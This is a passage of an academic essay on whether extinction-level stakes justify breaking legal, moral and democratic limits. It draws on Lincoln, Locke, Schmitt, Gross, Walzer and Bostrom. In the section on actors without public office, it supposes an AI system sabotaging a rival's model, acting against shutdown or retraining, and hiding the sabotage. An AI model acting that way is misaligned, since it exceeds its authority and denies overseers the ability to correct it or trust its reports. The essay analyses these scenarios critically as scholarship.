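The necessity defences depend on a court judging the act afterwards and on everyone accepting its ruling. In a bad enough crisis, neither may happen. Lawyers and political theorists disagree about the legal status of an emergency measure that goes beyond the ordinary rules. Some place it inside the law, arguing that a constitution can provide for emergencies. Others place it outside the law, as a breach for which someone must answer. Still others place it above the law, arguing that legal order itself depends on a ruler who can suspend it. The choice affects what the override premise can prove, because someone acting inside the law must point to a legal power, someone acting outside it stays liable even if the act was right, and someone above it answers to nobody.

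### Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus

Abraham Lincoln's conduct in 1861 is a useful test of all these views. A writ of habeas corpus is a court order that requires a jailer to produce a prisoner and explain the detention. The US Constitution allows the writ to be suspended only when public safety requires it during a rebellion or invasion, but does not specify who may suspend it.

By late April 1861 the Civil War had begun, Virginia had left the Union, and the railways linking Washington to the North ran through Baltimore, where a mob had attacked Union troops. Congress was not sitting. On 27 April Lincoln authorised his commanding general to suspend the writ of habeas corpus near the military line between Philadelphia and Washington. *Lincoln's Suspension of the Writ of Habeas Corpus* (Dueholm, 2008) recounts that soldiers then arrested a Marylander, John Merryman, for training men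 to fight for the Confederacy. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the army to produce him, and the general in charge refused. Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend the writ, partly because the Constitution's suspension clause appears in the article on legislative powers, but Lincoln ignored the ruling.

When Congress met on 4 July, Lincoln's *Message to Congress in Special Session* asked whether "all the laws, but one" should go unexecuted, and the government collapse, to avoid violating that one. Lincoln went on to deny that he had broken any law, though people often quote the question as an admission that he had done so to save the country. He argued that the clause was meant for emergencies and that its framers could not have intended the danger to run its course until Congress could assemble. He was less confident about his calls for three-year volunteers and a larger army and navy,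 which he had made "whether strictly legal or not", trusting Congress to ratify them.

Congress did so within about a month, making Lincoln's military orders as valid as if it had expressly authorised them beforehand, according to Justia. The provision covered the army, the navy, the militia and volunteers, and did not mention habeas corpus. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Habeas Corpus* says Congress ratified Lincoln's actions "in all respects" that August, which seems too broad. Dueholm reports that Senator Lyman Trumbull opposed ratifying the past suspensions because doing so might imply that Lincoln had no power to order new ones.

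Congress did not legislate on the writ until March 1863. *An Act relating to Habeas Corpus* provided that the president "is authorized" to suspend it during the rebellion. That wording let supporters of Lincoln's claim believe that Congress was recognising a power he already had. By then Lincoln had also suspended the writ nationwide for everyone in military custody.

The claim of urgency was strongest in April and weakened quickly. Lincoln had chosen July for the special session of Congress. On 2 July, two days before it opened, he authorised a further suspension of habeas corpus between Philadelphia and New York, which was friendly territory. He never asked Congress for permission.

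### Locke and the power to act without a rule

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives the classic defence of a ruler who acts without legal permission. Locke defines prerogative as the executive's power to act for the public good without a law, and sometimes against one. He argues that this power is needed because legislatures are slow and do not always sit, and nobody can foresee every accident. In his example, it may be right to pull down an innocent neighbour's house to stop a fire spreading, even if the law forbids it. Lincoln's April order fits this account well, but his later ones fit less well because Locke expected the executive to fill gaps only until the legislature could conveniently meet.

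It is hard to say whether Locke's prerogative lies inside or outside the law. It can contradict a statute, but it comes from the trust on which people set up a government. The law professor Oren Gross thinks Locke asks too little of rulers. In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) reads Locke as saying that the people consent to prerogative in general and in advance, so a ruler who used it well needs no further approval. On this reading, if the people think he used it badly, their only remedy is revolution.

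Locke allowed a milder remedy. The people can limit prerogative by passing laws, and he thought this took nothing from the ruler that was rightfully his. He expected revolution to be rare, because it would happen only when a majority felt the harm. He also recognised that good rulers could endanger liberty, since worse successors would cite their actions as precedents. But these remedies all require people to see what the power did to them. Locke thought that whether an act tended to help or hurt the people would "easily decide" a dispute. This is too optimistic when the act is meant to prevent an extinction, because if it succeeds, nobody will observe what it prevented.

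### Schmitt and Agamben

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, put the response to an emergency above the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he held that general rules cannot settle how they apply to particular cases, so some authority has to decide. He also held that rules presuppose a normal situation, so none applies in chaos, and that nobody can list in advance all the forms chaos might take. He concluded that someone has to decide both that an emergency exists and what to do about it, and that this person is the real ruler. Philosophy Now's *Carl Schmitt (1888-1985)* quotes his 1922 definition: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception".

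A year earlier, in *Dictatorship*, Schmitt had distinguished two kinds of emergency ruler. A commissarial dictator receives a limited task, suspends the constitution in order to protect it, and leaves when the task is done, as the early Roman dictators did. A sovereign dictator aims to remove the existing constitution and claims to act for the people's power to make a new one. In the full book version of *State of Exception*, the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben notes that Schmitt used Lincoln as an example of the first kind. The label is only partly right, because Lincoln preserved the Union but the war ended with slavery abolished and a different order from the one he had set out to restore. While an emergency lasts, it may be impossible to tell which kind of dictator is in charge.

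Schmitt's contemporary Hans Kelsen raised the powerful objection that a state is simply a legal order, so a person can act for it only if a legal rule gives them that role. On this view, a president who declares an emergency is using a legal power, and other rules can limit it or let a court review it. Schmitt conceded that a constitution can name who is to act, but argued that dividing the decision among several bodies only postpones the problem, because one of them will prevail when they disagree. The Merryman affair supports him up to a point, since the army obeyed Lincoln rather than Taney's ruling. But it shows only that Lincoln won that dispute. He still reported to Congress, needed it to pay for the war, and had to stand for re-election in 1864.

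Agamben, in *State of Exception*, accepts much of Schmitt's description. Schmitt's exception was supposed to suspend the rules temporarily so that they could apply again later, but Agamben argues that it has become the normal way of governing, in democracies as well as dictatorships. Governments make law by decree and parliaments routinely approve it afterwards. His extreme case is Nazi Germany, where a decree of February 1933 suspended the constitution's guarantees of individual liberty and nobody ever revoked it. In his view, the whole regime was legally a twelve-year state of exception. He finds something similar in President George W. Bush's order of November 2001 on the detention of foreign terrorism suspects, which left them neither prisoners of war nor people accused of a crime.

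Agamben's account can explain why a 27 April order about one railway line had become a national policy by September 1862, but it has trouble explaining why some exceptions end. The Union held a contested presidential election during the war and restored the writ afterwards. *Agamben, Hegel, and the State of Exception* raises the related difficulty that if the exception suspends every legal standard, none is left for judging what should come next, and a liberal democracy is no more likely to follow than a totalitarian state.

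The complaint that Agamben treats very different measures alike grew louder in 2020, when he attacked Italy's lockdowns as another expansion of the exception. The online encyclopaedia entry *Giorgio Agamben* reports that public health experts and fellow philosophers criticised him sharply. He replied that he was asking what the response was doing to political life, not how grave the disease was. That is a fair question, but an official must also ask how grave the danger is. A theory that leaves this out gives officials a reason to be wary of the emergency argument but no way to test it.

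### Writing the emergency into law

A simpler answer to Schmitt is to give the government emergency powers by law. Gross calls this accommodation, and it can take several forms. Judges can read existing rights more narrowly in a crisis, legislatures can pass special emergency statutes, and presidents can claim powers that they say the constitution always contained. The habeas corpus clause is the plainest example. Taney and Lincoln agreed that it allowed suspension during a rebellion, and disagreed only about who could order it.

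Gross objects that these powers rarely stay within the emergency. Governments find new uses for them, courts treat wartime rulings as precedents, and people get used to measures that once shocked them. Politicians grant such powers more easily because they assume a clear line between emergencies and normal life, which Gross thinks does not exist. Defenders of accommodation reply that it is still safer than the alternative, because a later legislature can repeal a bad emergency statute, whereas officials who have learned to ignore the law may keep doing so. Bruce Ackerman's proposed emergency constitution, discussed in the section on time limits, is meant to make repeal the default.

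The 1863 Act is evidence for both sides. It required the government to give federal judges lists of its political prisoners, and to release those whom a grand jury had not indicted, if they took an oath of allegiance. This would have put a short limit on detention without indictment, which had been open-ended. The limit was sensible, but it depended on the president to supply the lists, which were due only "as soon as may be practicable". Dueholm concludes that apparently none were forthcoming and that Lincoln had successfully evaded the law.

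### Breaking the law openly

Gross himself argues that the rules should stay strict and that officials should sometimes break them. In his extra-legal measures model, an official who believes that only an illegal act can protect the public may commit it, provided she openly admits what she did. The public then decides what happens to her, directly or through its representatives. It can prosecute her, sue her or vote her out. It can also ratify the act by re-electing her or passing a law that protects her from liability.

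The model depends on separating the question of what to do in the crisis from the question of whether the act was still a wrong for which somebody must make amends. Locke had joined the two. Gross thinks that an act can be the right choice in practice and still be wrong, and that necessity alone never makes it legal. He would therefore keep an absolute ban on torture, while accepting that interrogators will probably break it in a ticking-bomb case. The judge Richard Posner took a similar position. First Things' *State of Emergency* quotes him as writing that torture might sometimes be justified against terrorism but should never be "legally justified".

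Gross's best example is George Little, a naval captain. During hostilities with France, Congress allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams ordered captains to seize those sailing from French ports as well, and Little captured a Danish ship, the *Flying Fish*, under that order. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the president's order could not make the seizure legal, and Little had to pay damages. Congress later reimbursed him, but nobody could have guaranteed that in advance. When a court fined General Andrew Jackson $1,000 for defying it and jailing a judge at New Orleans in 1815, Congress took 29 years to repay him.

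Gross suggests that Lincoln can be read as following this model, and quotes the phrase "whether strictly legal or not" as if it covered everything Lincoln had done. In Lincoln's message, the phrase refers to enlarging the armed forces. There he did roughly what Gross recommends: he admitted that he might have exceeded his powers and asked Congress to decide. But he claimed that his actions on habeas corpus were legal, so he gave the public no admitted breach to ratify.

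One weakness in Gross's model is that an official who is prepared to break the law in an emergency may also decide that the emergency requires secrecy. Thomas Jefferson, whom Gross treats as a forerunner, admitted in a private letter that buying Louisiana went beyond the Constitution. Critics also worry that officials who get away with one illegal act will become more willing to break the law again. Gross replies that the risk of punishment makes officials hesitate, and that having to give reasons later limits what they do now.

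This reply works for a captain deciding whether to seize a ship, but less well when the feared harm is extinction. Someone who sincerely believes that everyone will otherwise die has little reason to fear prison, so the model would deter people who are doubtful or self-interested but not those who are confident and mistaken. If the act itself caused a catastrophe, the public might not survive to judge it.

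### Legality throughout

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks both accommodation and Gross's model concede too much. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006) he argues that legality requires more than a statute that permits the act. The government must also give reasons that an independent body can test, and treat the people it acts against as entitled to those reasons. Emergency powers can meet this standard with good enough institutions, such as specialist tribunals that can examine secret evidence.

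Dyzenhaus distinguishes legal black holes, where no law constrains the government, from grey holes, where some legal controls exist but are too weak to change what it does. He considers grey holes worse because they let the government look lawful. One of his main examples is *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941). A British regulation allowed the Home Secretary to detain a person if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that they had hostile associations. The House of Lords held that it was enough for the minister to think he had reasonable cause. Lord Atkin dissented, insisting that the words required actual grounds, and British judges later accepted his view.

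By this standard, Taney was right to demand a legal basis for holding Merryman, even though he could not enforce his order. The prisoner lists required by the 1863 Act were also the right sort of control, but without them the Act came close to being a grey hole.

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, replies that holes of this kind are unavoidable. Judges know less than the executive about the threat, they fear being blamed for a disaster, and flexible standards such as "reasonable" let them defer without saying so. Dyzenhaus can accept much of this as a description, but he answers that judges who defer have failed in their duty, and that a judge who can do nothing else should at least state publicly that the government is acting without law. Atkin's dissent freed nobody in 1941, but it gave later judges a reason not to repeat the mistake. This benefit matters in a series of emergencies,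 but less so when the feared mistake could not be corrected afterwards.

### Leaving it to politics

Vermeule and Eric Posner, Richard Posner's son and a law professor at Chicago, draw the opposite conclusion from the same record. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011) they argue that law cannot bind the executive in a crisis and that people should stop expecting it to. Legislatures act late and hand over broad powers, as Congress did after the attacks of September 2001 and in the financial crisis of 2008. Courts defer until the danger has passed. Politics restrains presidents instead, because they need votes, money and public trust. A distrusted president may even limit himself, for example by appointing members of the other party or an independent commission.

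Lincoln's case fits this theory better than any of the others. Taney's ruling had no effect on him, and he worked around the limits Congress set. But the arrests helped the Democrats gain seats in the House in 1862, and by August 1864 Lincoln privately expected to lose the presidency.

An obvious objection is that politics protects only the people voters care about, and a majority may be content for the government to lock up an unpopular minority. Posner and Vermeule answer that courts have not done much better, and the Supreme Court's approval of measures against Japanese Americans in the Second World War supports this. They also think that fears of dictatorship are exaggerated in a rich country with an educated population. But the political checks they rely on depend partly on law. Voters can punish a president only if he holds the election, counts the votes honestly and leaves newspapers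 free to report what he did. Lincoln did hold the 1864 election, and a theory on which law never binds presidents in a crisis overstates how much of that was luck.

### Actors without public office

Nearly all these writers have in mind an official who is accountable to the public. A laboratory head who wants to break into a competitor's network is accountable to a board and investors, and an AI system only to its developer, if to anyone.

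Locke gives prerogative only to the executive, and the rights he leaves to private people in the *Second Treatise of Government* offer a private actor little support here. A person may use force against an attacker when the law cannot intervene in time, but this right concerns an attack already under way, not a forecast about a machine in three weeks' time. "Any single man" who suffers under power exercised without right, and has no judge on earth, may also "appeal to heaven", which for Locke meant resistance. That is a right against rulers, and Locke relied on the majority's reluctance to rise up to keep it from causing disorder. A secret break-in doesn't need the majority's support, so their reluctance would not prevent it. On Locke's theory people also give up their private power to enforce natural law when they form a society, and dealings with foreigners pass to the government, so the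 government would decide whether to attack a datacentre abroad.

Schmitt's commissarial dictator needs a commission, and nobody has given the laboratory one. If the laboratory acted anyway and everyone had to accept the result, it would look more like his sovereign dictator, especially if it then decided who could build AI in future. Schmitt's theory could be used to show that the laboratory had taken power, but it gives no reason to think the laboratory should have done so.

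Agamben comes closest to including private actors. In a state of exception, he writes, both the state and a revolutionary organisation can claim the force of law. He recounts how Scipio Nasica asked a Roman consul in 133 BC to act against the reformer Tiberius Gracchus. The consul, who had the authority to act, considered the emergency and decided against violence. Nasica, who held no magistracy, then called on everyone who wanted to save the republic to follow him, and his followers beat Gracchus to death. Anyone can make such a claim, and Agamben gives no way to tell a good one from a bad one.

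*First Things* argues that private institutions already reason like this, and gives the example of journalists who dropped their usual neutrality because they saw Donald Trump as a threat to democracy. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a newspaper that relaxes its standards sets aside its own rule, while a laboratory that breaks into a rival's network overrides one that protects the rival.

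Accommodation could cover a company if a legislature gave it emergency powers beforehand or protected it later. The 1863 Act protected officers and "any other person" who had acted under the president's authority. A laboratory that broke in at a president's request might hope for similar protection, but one that acted on its own could not claim that authority. Dyzenhaus would also require a court or tribunal able to test the company's reasons, because without one a company that takes on a public task is exercising arbitrary power, however good its reasons are. Posner and Vermeule's argument hardly applies to a company. They trust presidents without legal limits because voters can remove them, and nobody outside a company elects its head.

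Gross's model is the easiest to adapt. The laboratory head could announce the break-in, hand over the records and stand trial, and a jury could acquit or a president could pardon. But the public in the laboratory's own country would judge the case, and the people whose network it attacked live in another country and might reasonably refuse to accept a foreign president's pardon.

An AI system that sabotaged a rival could also report what it had done. It could not pay damages or serve a sentence, so its developer would face the penalties for a decision that no human at the company had made. The developer could retrain the system or shut it down, but that threat would deter only a system that tried to avoid those outcomes, and such a system would also have a reason to hide the sabotage.

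## Whether extinction stakes override moral and political limits

Gross would let the public judge an official who broke the law to protect them, but they would still need a standard for deciding whether the act was right. If the laboratory head is right about the stakes, the urgency, the lack of a lawful alternative and the effect of the break-in, only the override premise is in dispute.

The premise covers two kinds of limit. Some protect people from harm, such as the rule against killing datacentre technicians. Others determine who has the authority to decide, and they apply even if nobody gets hurt. A break-in that wipes a dangerous model mainly violates the second kind, while a missile strike violates both.

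### Supreme emergency

The best-known account of when a community may break the first kind of limit is in the political philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer defends a strict rule against attacking civilians but allows an exception in what Winston Churchill had called a supreme emergency, when the danger is both close and of an unusual and horrible kind. A country may not bomb civilians just to avoid losing an ordinary war, and a country that faces a horrible but distant danger still has time to look for another way out.

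Walzer's example is the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in June 1940, Britain had no army that could return to the continent, and bombers were almost its only means of hurting Germany. The bombers could not hit anything much smaller than a city. An official study in 1941 found that only about a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. Walzer thought a Nazi victory would be such a great evil that British leaders could deliberately bomb civilians while they had no other way to prevent it. He described this as wagering a definite crime against an immeasurable evil.

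In Walzer's view, the emergency that permitted the bombing had passed well before the bombing reached its height, because Britain could expect to avoid defeat by other means once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting Germany. But Britain had built a large bomber force by then and kept using it. Most of the German civilians killed in the bombing therefore died without any such justification.

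Human extinction easily meets the condition about the nature of the danger, and a danger three weeks away is close by any standard. On both counts the laboratory head has a stronger case than Churchill had. But Walzer gives the permission to political communities and the leaders who act for them. He doesn't think a private person may kill an innocent bystander to survive, even in an emergency. The laboratory head could answer that this emergency threatens every political community at once. That is a good reason to think someone may act, but it doesn't make a company the representative of the people it would act for.

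Walzer also holds that the victims keep their rights, and that leaders who override those rights in a supreme emergency are guilty of doing so. He saw some value in Britain's refusal to honour Arthur Harris, who had commanded the bombers, because the refusal reaffirmed the rule that the bombing had broken. This conclusion is weaker than the one the emergency argument needs. The override premise is that the limit no longer applies, but Walzer thinks the act is still wrong even when leaders have to commit it.

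The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether the supreme emergency exception must be neutral, meaning that a country's enemies could use it too. If so, the competitor could invoke it against the laboratory, perhaps because it believes its own system is the only defence against a worse one. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that if supreme emergencies exist as Walzer describes them, any situation that justifies war must be one. On that view, an official who called the missile strike an ordinary act of war, with the technicians' deaths as a side effect, would still have to show that there was a supreme emergency.

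The break-in has an easier standard to meet than a preventive war would. In a preface he added in 2006, Walzer argued that states may use limited force, such as embargoes and no-fly zones, to contain a dangerous regime when a preventive war would be wrong. Limited force does not have war's "unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences". Wiping one model is closer to a no-fly zone than to an invasion, if the damage stays where the laboratory intends. But Walzer's example was the containment of Iraq after 1991, which the United Nations had endorsed. He thought the containment failed partly because too few states shared the work.

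### Thresholds

Walzer's exception resembles a wider view called threshold deontology. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. The strictest allow no exceptions, and Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Most people find this hard to accept when the world might perish. Threshold deontologists therefore say that a moral constraint holds until the harm at stake passes some very high level. Above that level, the consequences determine whether the act is right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, a person may not torture an innocent to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand.

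The obvious objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If a thousand lives justify torture, it is hard to see why 900 do not. The legal scholar Larry Alexander has argued that thresholds also have strange effects just below the line, where there seems to be a reason to put an extra person in danger. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, a bomb threatens 999 people, and killing one innocent person would save them all. The killing is forbidden, so 999 people die. But if someone puts one more person in danger, the killing becomes permissible, and only one person dies.

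A defender could refuse the exception to anyone who raised the number of people in danger past the threshold, as California refuses the necessity defence to a defendant who substantially contributed to the emergency. That would remove the incentive to do so, but it would not explain why a stranger who finds people in danger may kill if there are 1,000 of them but not if there are 999. A better reply is probably that a threshold can exist even if its exact location is unclear. People disagree about when evening becomes night, but they agree that midnight is night. Eight billion deaths are far beyond any threshold that a moderate deontologist is likely to defend, so the laboratory head, who is right about the facts, need not know exactly where the threshold is.

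The difficulty returns when extinction is only probable. If the threshold is 1,000 expected deaths, a one-in-eight-million chance of extinction reaches it, which would permit torturing an innocent person to prevent a danger that almost certainly does not exist. If the threshold counts only deaths that are nearly certain, a 10 per cent chance of extinction never reaches it, even though that amounts to 800 million expected deaths. To avoid both results, a threshold deontologist seems to need a second threshold, for probability, which will look just as arbitrary as the first.

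Some philosophers prefer a sliding scale, on which a worse act must prevent more harm to be justified. Stepping on a baby, for example, would have to prevent far more harm than stepping on a snail. This fits the AI cases well, because the break-in would need much less to justify it than the missile strike. But a sliding scale may permit exactly the same acts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to harm the agent does personally. A person who adopts it accepts that preventing a large enough harm could justify any act.

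It is also unclear how to reason once the stakes pass the threshold. If killing ten technicians would avert extinction, the stakes cannot justify killing a thousand instead just because it is quicker. Some limit must still apply, and the natural candidate is that the act should do no more harm than necessary.

### Small chances of very large losses

Expected value offers a way to avoid thresholds altogether. To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. There are about 8 billion people alive. An act with a one-in-a-million chance of saving them all therefore saves 8,000 lives in expectation:

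1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

An act expected to save 8,000 lives still comes out 7,900 ahead if it would certainly kill 100 people. The same calculation would support torture, an assassination or a missile strike on a city district, provided that fewer than 8,000 people died. The numbers grow much larger if future people count. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of research on existential risk, reports a low estimate by Jason Matheny of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth. At that number, the calculation would favour sacrificing a billion living people for any chance of preventing extinction greater than one in ten million.

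But this calculation leaves out the chance that the act itself causes a catastrophe, and the case changes quickly once that chance is included. The laboratory's intrusion tool might escape, or the other country might mistake the break-in for the start of a war and respond with nuclear weapons.

| Chance that the act prevents extinction | Chance that the act causes extinction | Certain deaths | Expected lives saved |
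|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | None | 100 | 7,900 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million | 100 | 3,900 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 100 | −100 |

If the act is as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it, the two chances cancel and only the 100 certain deaths remain. If *p* is the chance that the act prevents extinction, *q* the chance that it causes it, and *k* the number of people it certainly kills, the expected number of lives saved is (*p* − *q*) × 8 billion − *k*. With 100 certain deaths, the act saves lives on average only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than one in 80 million. Nobody can measure the risks of a covert attack that finely. Someone who acts on a one-in-a-million chance is guessing which of two tiny numbers is larger, and people who have already decided to act are likely to guess in their own favour. In his 2006 preface, Walzer rejected a cost-benefit case for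 invading Iraq on similar grounds. The case needed an optimistic view of the war's costs, and he thought that nobody is morally entitled to such optimism when the risks fall on other people.

Cremer and Kemp raise a related problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and promises someone 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for their wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that its expected value exceeds the wallet's. Anyone who always maximises expected value must hand over the wallet, and would also have to act on any sufficiently alarming story about extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept that some philosophers have good reasons for tolerating this result, but they know of no consistent and practical way to avoid it. They suggest that the field should require a danger to be plausible before spending much effort on it.

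These objections do not defeat the argument in the laboratory head's case. If the break-in has a 50 per cent chance of preventing extinction and a 1 per cent chance of causing it, it saves 3.92 billion lives in expectation, and no plausible error about small risks would reverse that. The objections apply to people who believe extinction is unlikely but argue that its scale makes up for the low probability. Those people cannot justify their actions by appealing to a case in which the danger is real and the remedy works.

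### Safety and democratic procedure

The limits on who may decide raise a different question, because someone could accept every restriction on killing and still think that preventing extinction justifies ignoring a vote. The political theorist Ross Mittiga makes an argument of this sort about climate change in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021), which divides legitimacy into two levels. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in future. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways that the people under it can accept, which today usually means respecting democracy and basic rights. The two normally go together, but Mittiga argues that safety comes first when they conflict in an emergency.

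He gives two main reasons. The first is that standards of acceptable power change with time and place, while the need for safety does not. In the seventeenth century, Robert Filmer thought that a ruler's legitimacy depended on descent from Adam. During the COVID-19 pandemic, democracies delayed elections and restricted movement, often without putting their basic legitimacy in doubt. The second is that there can be "no democracy of desolation", because people have to be alive to govern themselves.

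On Mittiga's account, a climate emergency could justify a government in restricting meat, censoring climate denial, barring candidates with close ties to polluting industries, or overturning a referendum that had rejected a carbon tax. He allows such measures only if no other option can work at the required speed and scale, they have a reasonable chance of success, and they go no further than necessary. The government must also not be the source of the threat, as he thinks Chile's was in 2019 when it declared martial law against protests that its own police had inflamed. He presents the argument as a warning about what will become legitimate if governments let the crisis grow.

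Mittiga's argument from survival is stronger than his argument from changing standards, but a precondition for something doesn't always take priority over it. People need food before they can vote, but that doesn't entitle a government to cancel an election to improve the harvest. Survival does take priority when the loss would be total, because the vote would be lost too. The argument therefore fits human extinction better than most of the climate harms Mittiga describes, which would leave survivors with governments to run. The argument from changing standards is weaker because the demand for a say in government may have developed over time, but it can still bind the people who live under it now.

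Le Moine (2025), in *Weathering the Storm*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, argues that the two levels cannot be separated, because the way a state governs a crisis affects whose basic needs it meets. Rulers who are not accountable to a group may ignore it when deciding what safety requires. This matters more for the measures taken to prevent extinction than for extinction itself, which would spare nobody. For example, a government that shut down every large datacentre overnight would be choosing whose hospitals and payment systems failed.

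#### The reply from Lazar and Wallace

In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (2025), political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar and Chinese politics scholar Jeremy Wallace reject the turn to emergency rule, arguing that people confuse a crisis with an emergency. Anyone can call a situation a crisis, but an emergency is a legal condition that the proper authority must declare. They compare a crisis to a declaration of love and an emergency to a marriage contract. In their view, emergency powers are justified only when a danger is urgent, sudden and temporary, so that ordinary legislation is impossible or inappropriate. Climate change is urgent but neither sudden nor temporary, and "there is time to make laws".

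The most important objection that Lazar and Wallace draw from this is that overriding a legislature that could act but has chosen not to is a refusal of democracy. People who want to bypass legislatures on climate say that democracies *cannot* act, but they actually believe that democracies *will* not. Lazar and Wallace also compare making emergency powers routine to leaving a loaded gun on the table, because the next person to pick it up may serve another cause. Even in a real emergency, constitutional governments may act first but must then give reasons and submit to ratification and review.

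Mittiga (2025) replies in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* that he already accepts that emergency powers must be necessary, and that his critics have misread him as advocating authoritarian rule. For example, he denies their claim that he wants rule by experts and a ban on unorthodox candidates, though his 2021 article did list such a ban among the measures that an emergency might justify. The misunderstanding shows how easily people can repeat an argument that something would be permissible under strict conditions without mentioning the conditions.

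Mittiga's main reply is that an emergency need not be sudden. In his example, scientists find an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century and may wipe out most life. Countries can prevent this, but only if they begin sweeping joint action now and continue for decades. The danger is not sudden and the measures would not be temporary, yet Mittiga thinks this would plainly be an emergency that could justify special legal powers. He also asks who the "proper authorities" are when the industries causing the harm have captured governments. He proposes disruptive protest together with citizens' assemblies that have real legal power, ideally with members chosen by lot.

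The asteroid is a good counterexample to the requirement of suddenness, but a weaker objection to the point about time. A parliament with decades to prepare can pass an asteroid law, so nobody needs to act without one. The case becomes hard if parliament keeps refusing until the last date on which a rocket could still reach the asteroid. Lazar and Wallace would say that the people have decided, while Mittiga could say that a government which lets its citizens die has lost its claim to decide for them.

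The two sides also disagree about whether democracies handle climate change better than autocracies. Lazar and Wallace say they do, while Mittiga says the evidence favours neither. Later work gives each side some support. In *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?* (2025), Bernauer and Böhmelt report that liberal democracies tend to outperform autocracies, but find no evidence so far that a decline in democracy makes climate policy worse. In *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that regime type is not the main constraint, because fossil-fuel interests can capture policy under either. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace deny that they were defending existing institutions as they stand, and say democracy's strength is its ability to change them.

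The laboratory head's three-week deadline meets the test of suddenness much more easily than climate change does. If a legislature cannot meet in time, Lazar and Wallace's own reasoning allows a government to act first and seek approval afterwards. It does not allow a company to do the same, because a company cannot declare an emergency. It also would not cover a government that had heard the evidence a year earlier, voted against regulation, and later found itself facing a deadline.

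### Pre-emption and surveillance

The premise that extinction stakes can override moral and political limits dates back at least to 2002 in writing on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential. That year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his paper *Existential Risks* that countries should be ready to take pre-emptive action as a last resort. He imagined a state that insists on developing tiny self-replicating machines able to destroy the biosphere, outside any international control. Other states might not have time to reach a consensus. As Cremer and Kemp quote him, the mere decision to go ahead "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", which would justify violating that state's sovereignty. Bostrom reserved this for an extreme case where failing to act would probably lead to catastrophe.

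In using the word "aggression", Bostrom treats reckless development as if it were hostile. Walzer allows a state to strike first only if its opponent shows a manifest intent to injure, is actively preparing to do so, and has created a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. A company that builds a dangerous AI system may meet the last two conditions, but it normally has no wish to hurt anyone. Bostrom's position has some merit, because a state that knowingly risks the lives of everyone on Earth wrongs them even if it bears them no malice. But a hostile army can usually be seen at the border, whereas judging a developer reckless depends on how dangerous the technology is, and the developer may sincerely disagree about that.

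Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a weapon of mass destruction that anyone could make at home. Bostrom argues that if the urn contains a black ball, preventive policing and stronger global governance might be the only ways to survive it. He illustrates the policing with "freedom tags", devices with cameras and microphones that everybody would have to wear while officials and AI systems watched the feed. He acknowledges that such powers could serve a tyrant, but presents them as something a vulnerable world might need.

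The 2002 argument concerns a single act against an identified danger, whereas the 2019 argument concerns a permanent institution that, in some scenarios, would have to be in place before anyone had invented the dangerous technology. At that stage there would be no urgency of the kind the emergency argument requires, and governments would have years to ask people whether they wanted to live that way. The 2019 paper gives a reason to seek authorisation for such a system, but anyone who used it to justify building one in secret would be ignoring the emergency argument's requirement of urgency.

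Cremer and Kemp think that both proposals are dangerous. They argue that attempts to reduce a risk carry risks of their own, which researchers too often ignore, and that extinction is an ideal excuse for a government that wants more power. In the first version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2021) had already listed exceptional action among the problems that the field needed to address. Their main historical example is nuclear weapons. Because a war might begin with very little warning, the United States gave one person, the president, the power to launch a nuclear attack. Officials also built up an unprecedented system of military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp conclude that the country became less open and less democratic without necessarily becoming safer. (Kemp's wider evidence on how governments behave in crises belongs with the record of emergency powers.)

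Cremer and Kemp also object that Bostrom offers too few choices. If a technology could kill everyone, the obvious response is not to build it, but Bostrom considered it hardly realistic to give up technological development. They point out that states agreed in 1976 to ban the hostile use of weather modification, and that research on it seems to have declined afterwards. The organisations most likely to create extinction risks, such as military agencies and large technology companies, are also often the ones that would run the surveillance. These objections are strong against a permanent system of monitoring but weaker against the 2002 case, in which a treaty has already failed and a particular state is about to build the machine.

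### What authorisation is for

Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for putting decisions about extinction under democratic control. Diverse groups tend to make better judgements than small groups of experts. Voters can restrain extreme measures that a narrow elite might accept. And humanity's survival is a communal project, so the people whose future is at stake should help choose which risks to take.

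The first two reasons treat authorisation as a means to safety. If that were its whole purpose, the laboratory head could ignore it once the facts were settled, because a vote would have no error to correct or excess to restrain. The override premise would then be true almost by definition, but it would be of little practical use, since an actor who is right about everything looks the same as one who is confident and wrong. The section on predicted emergencies covers how much allowance to make for such errors.

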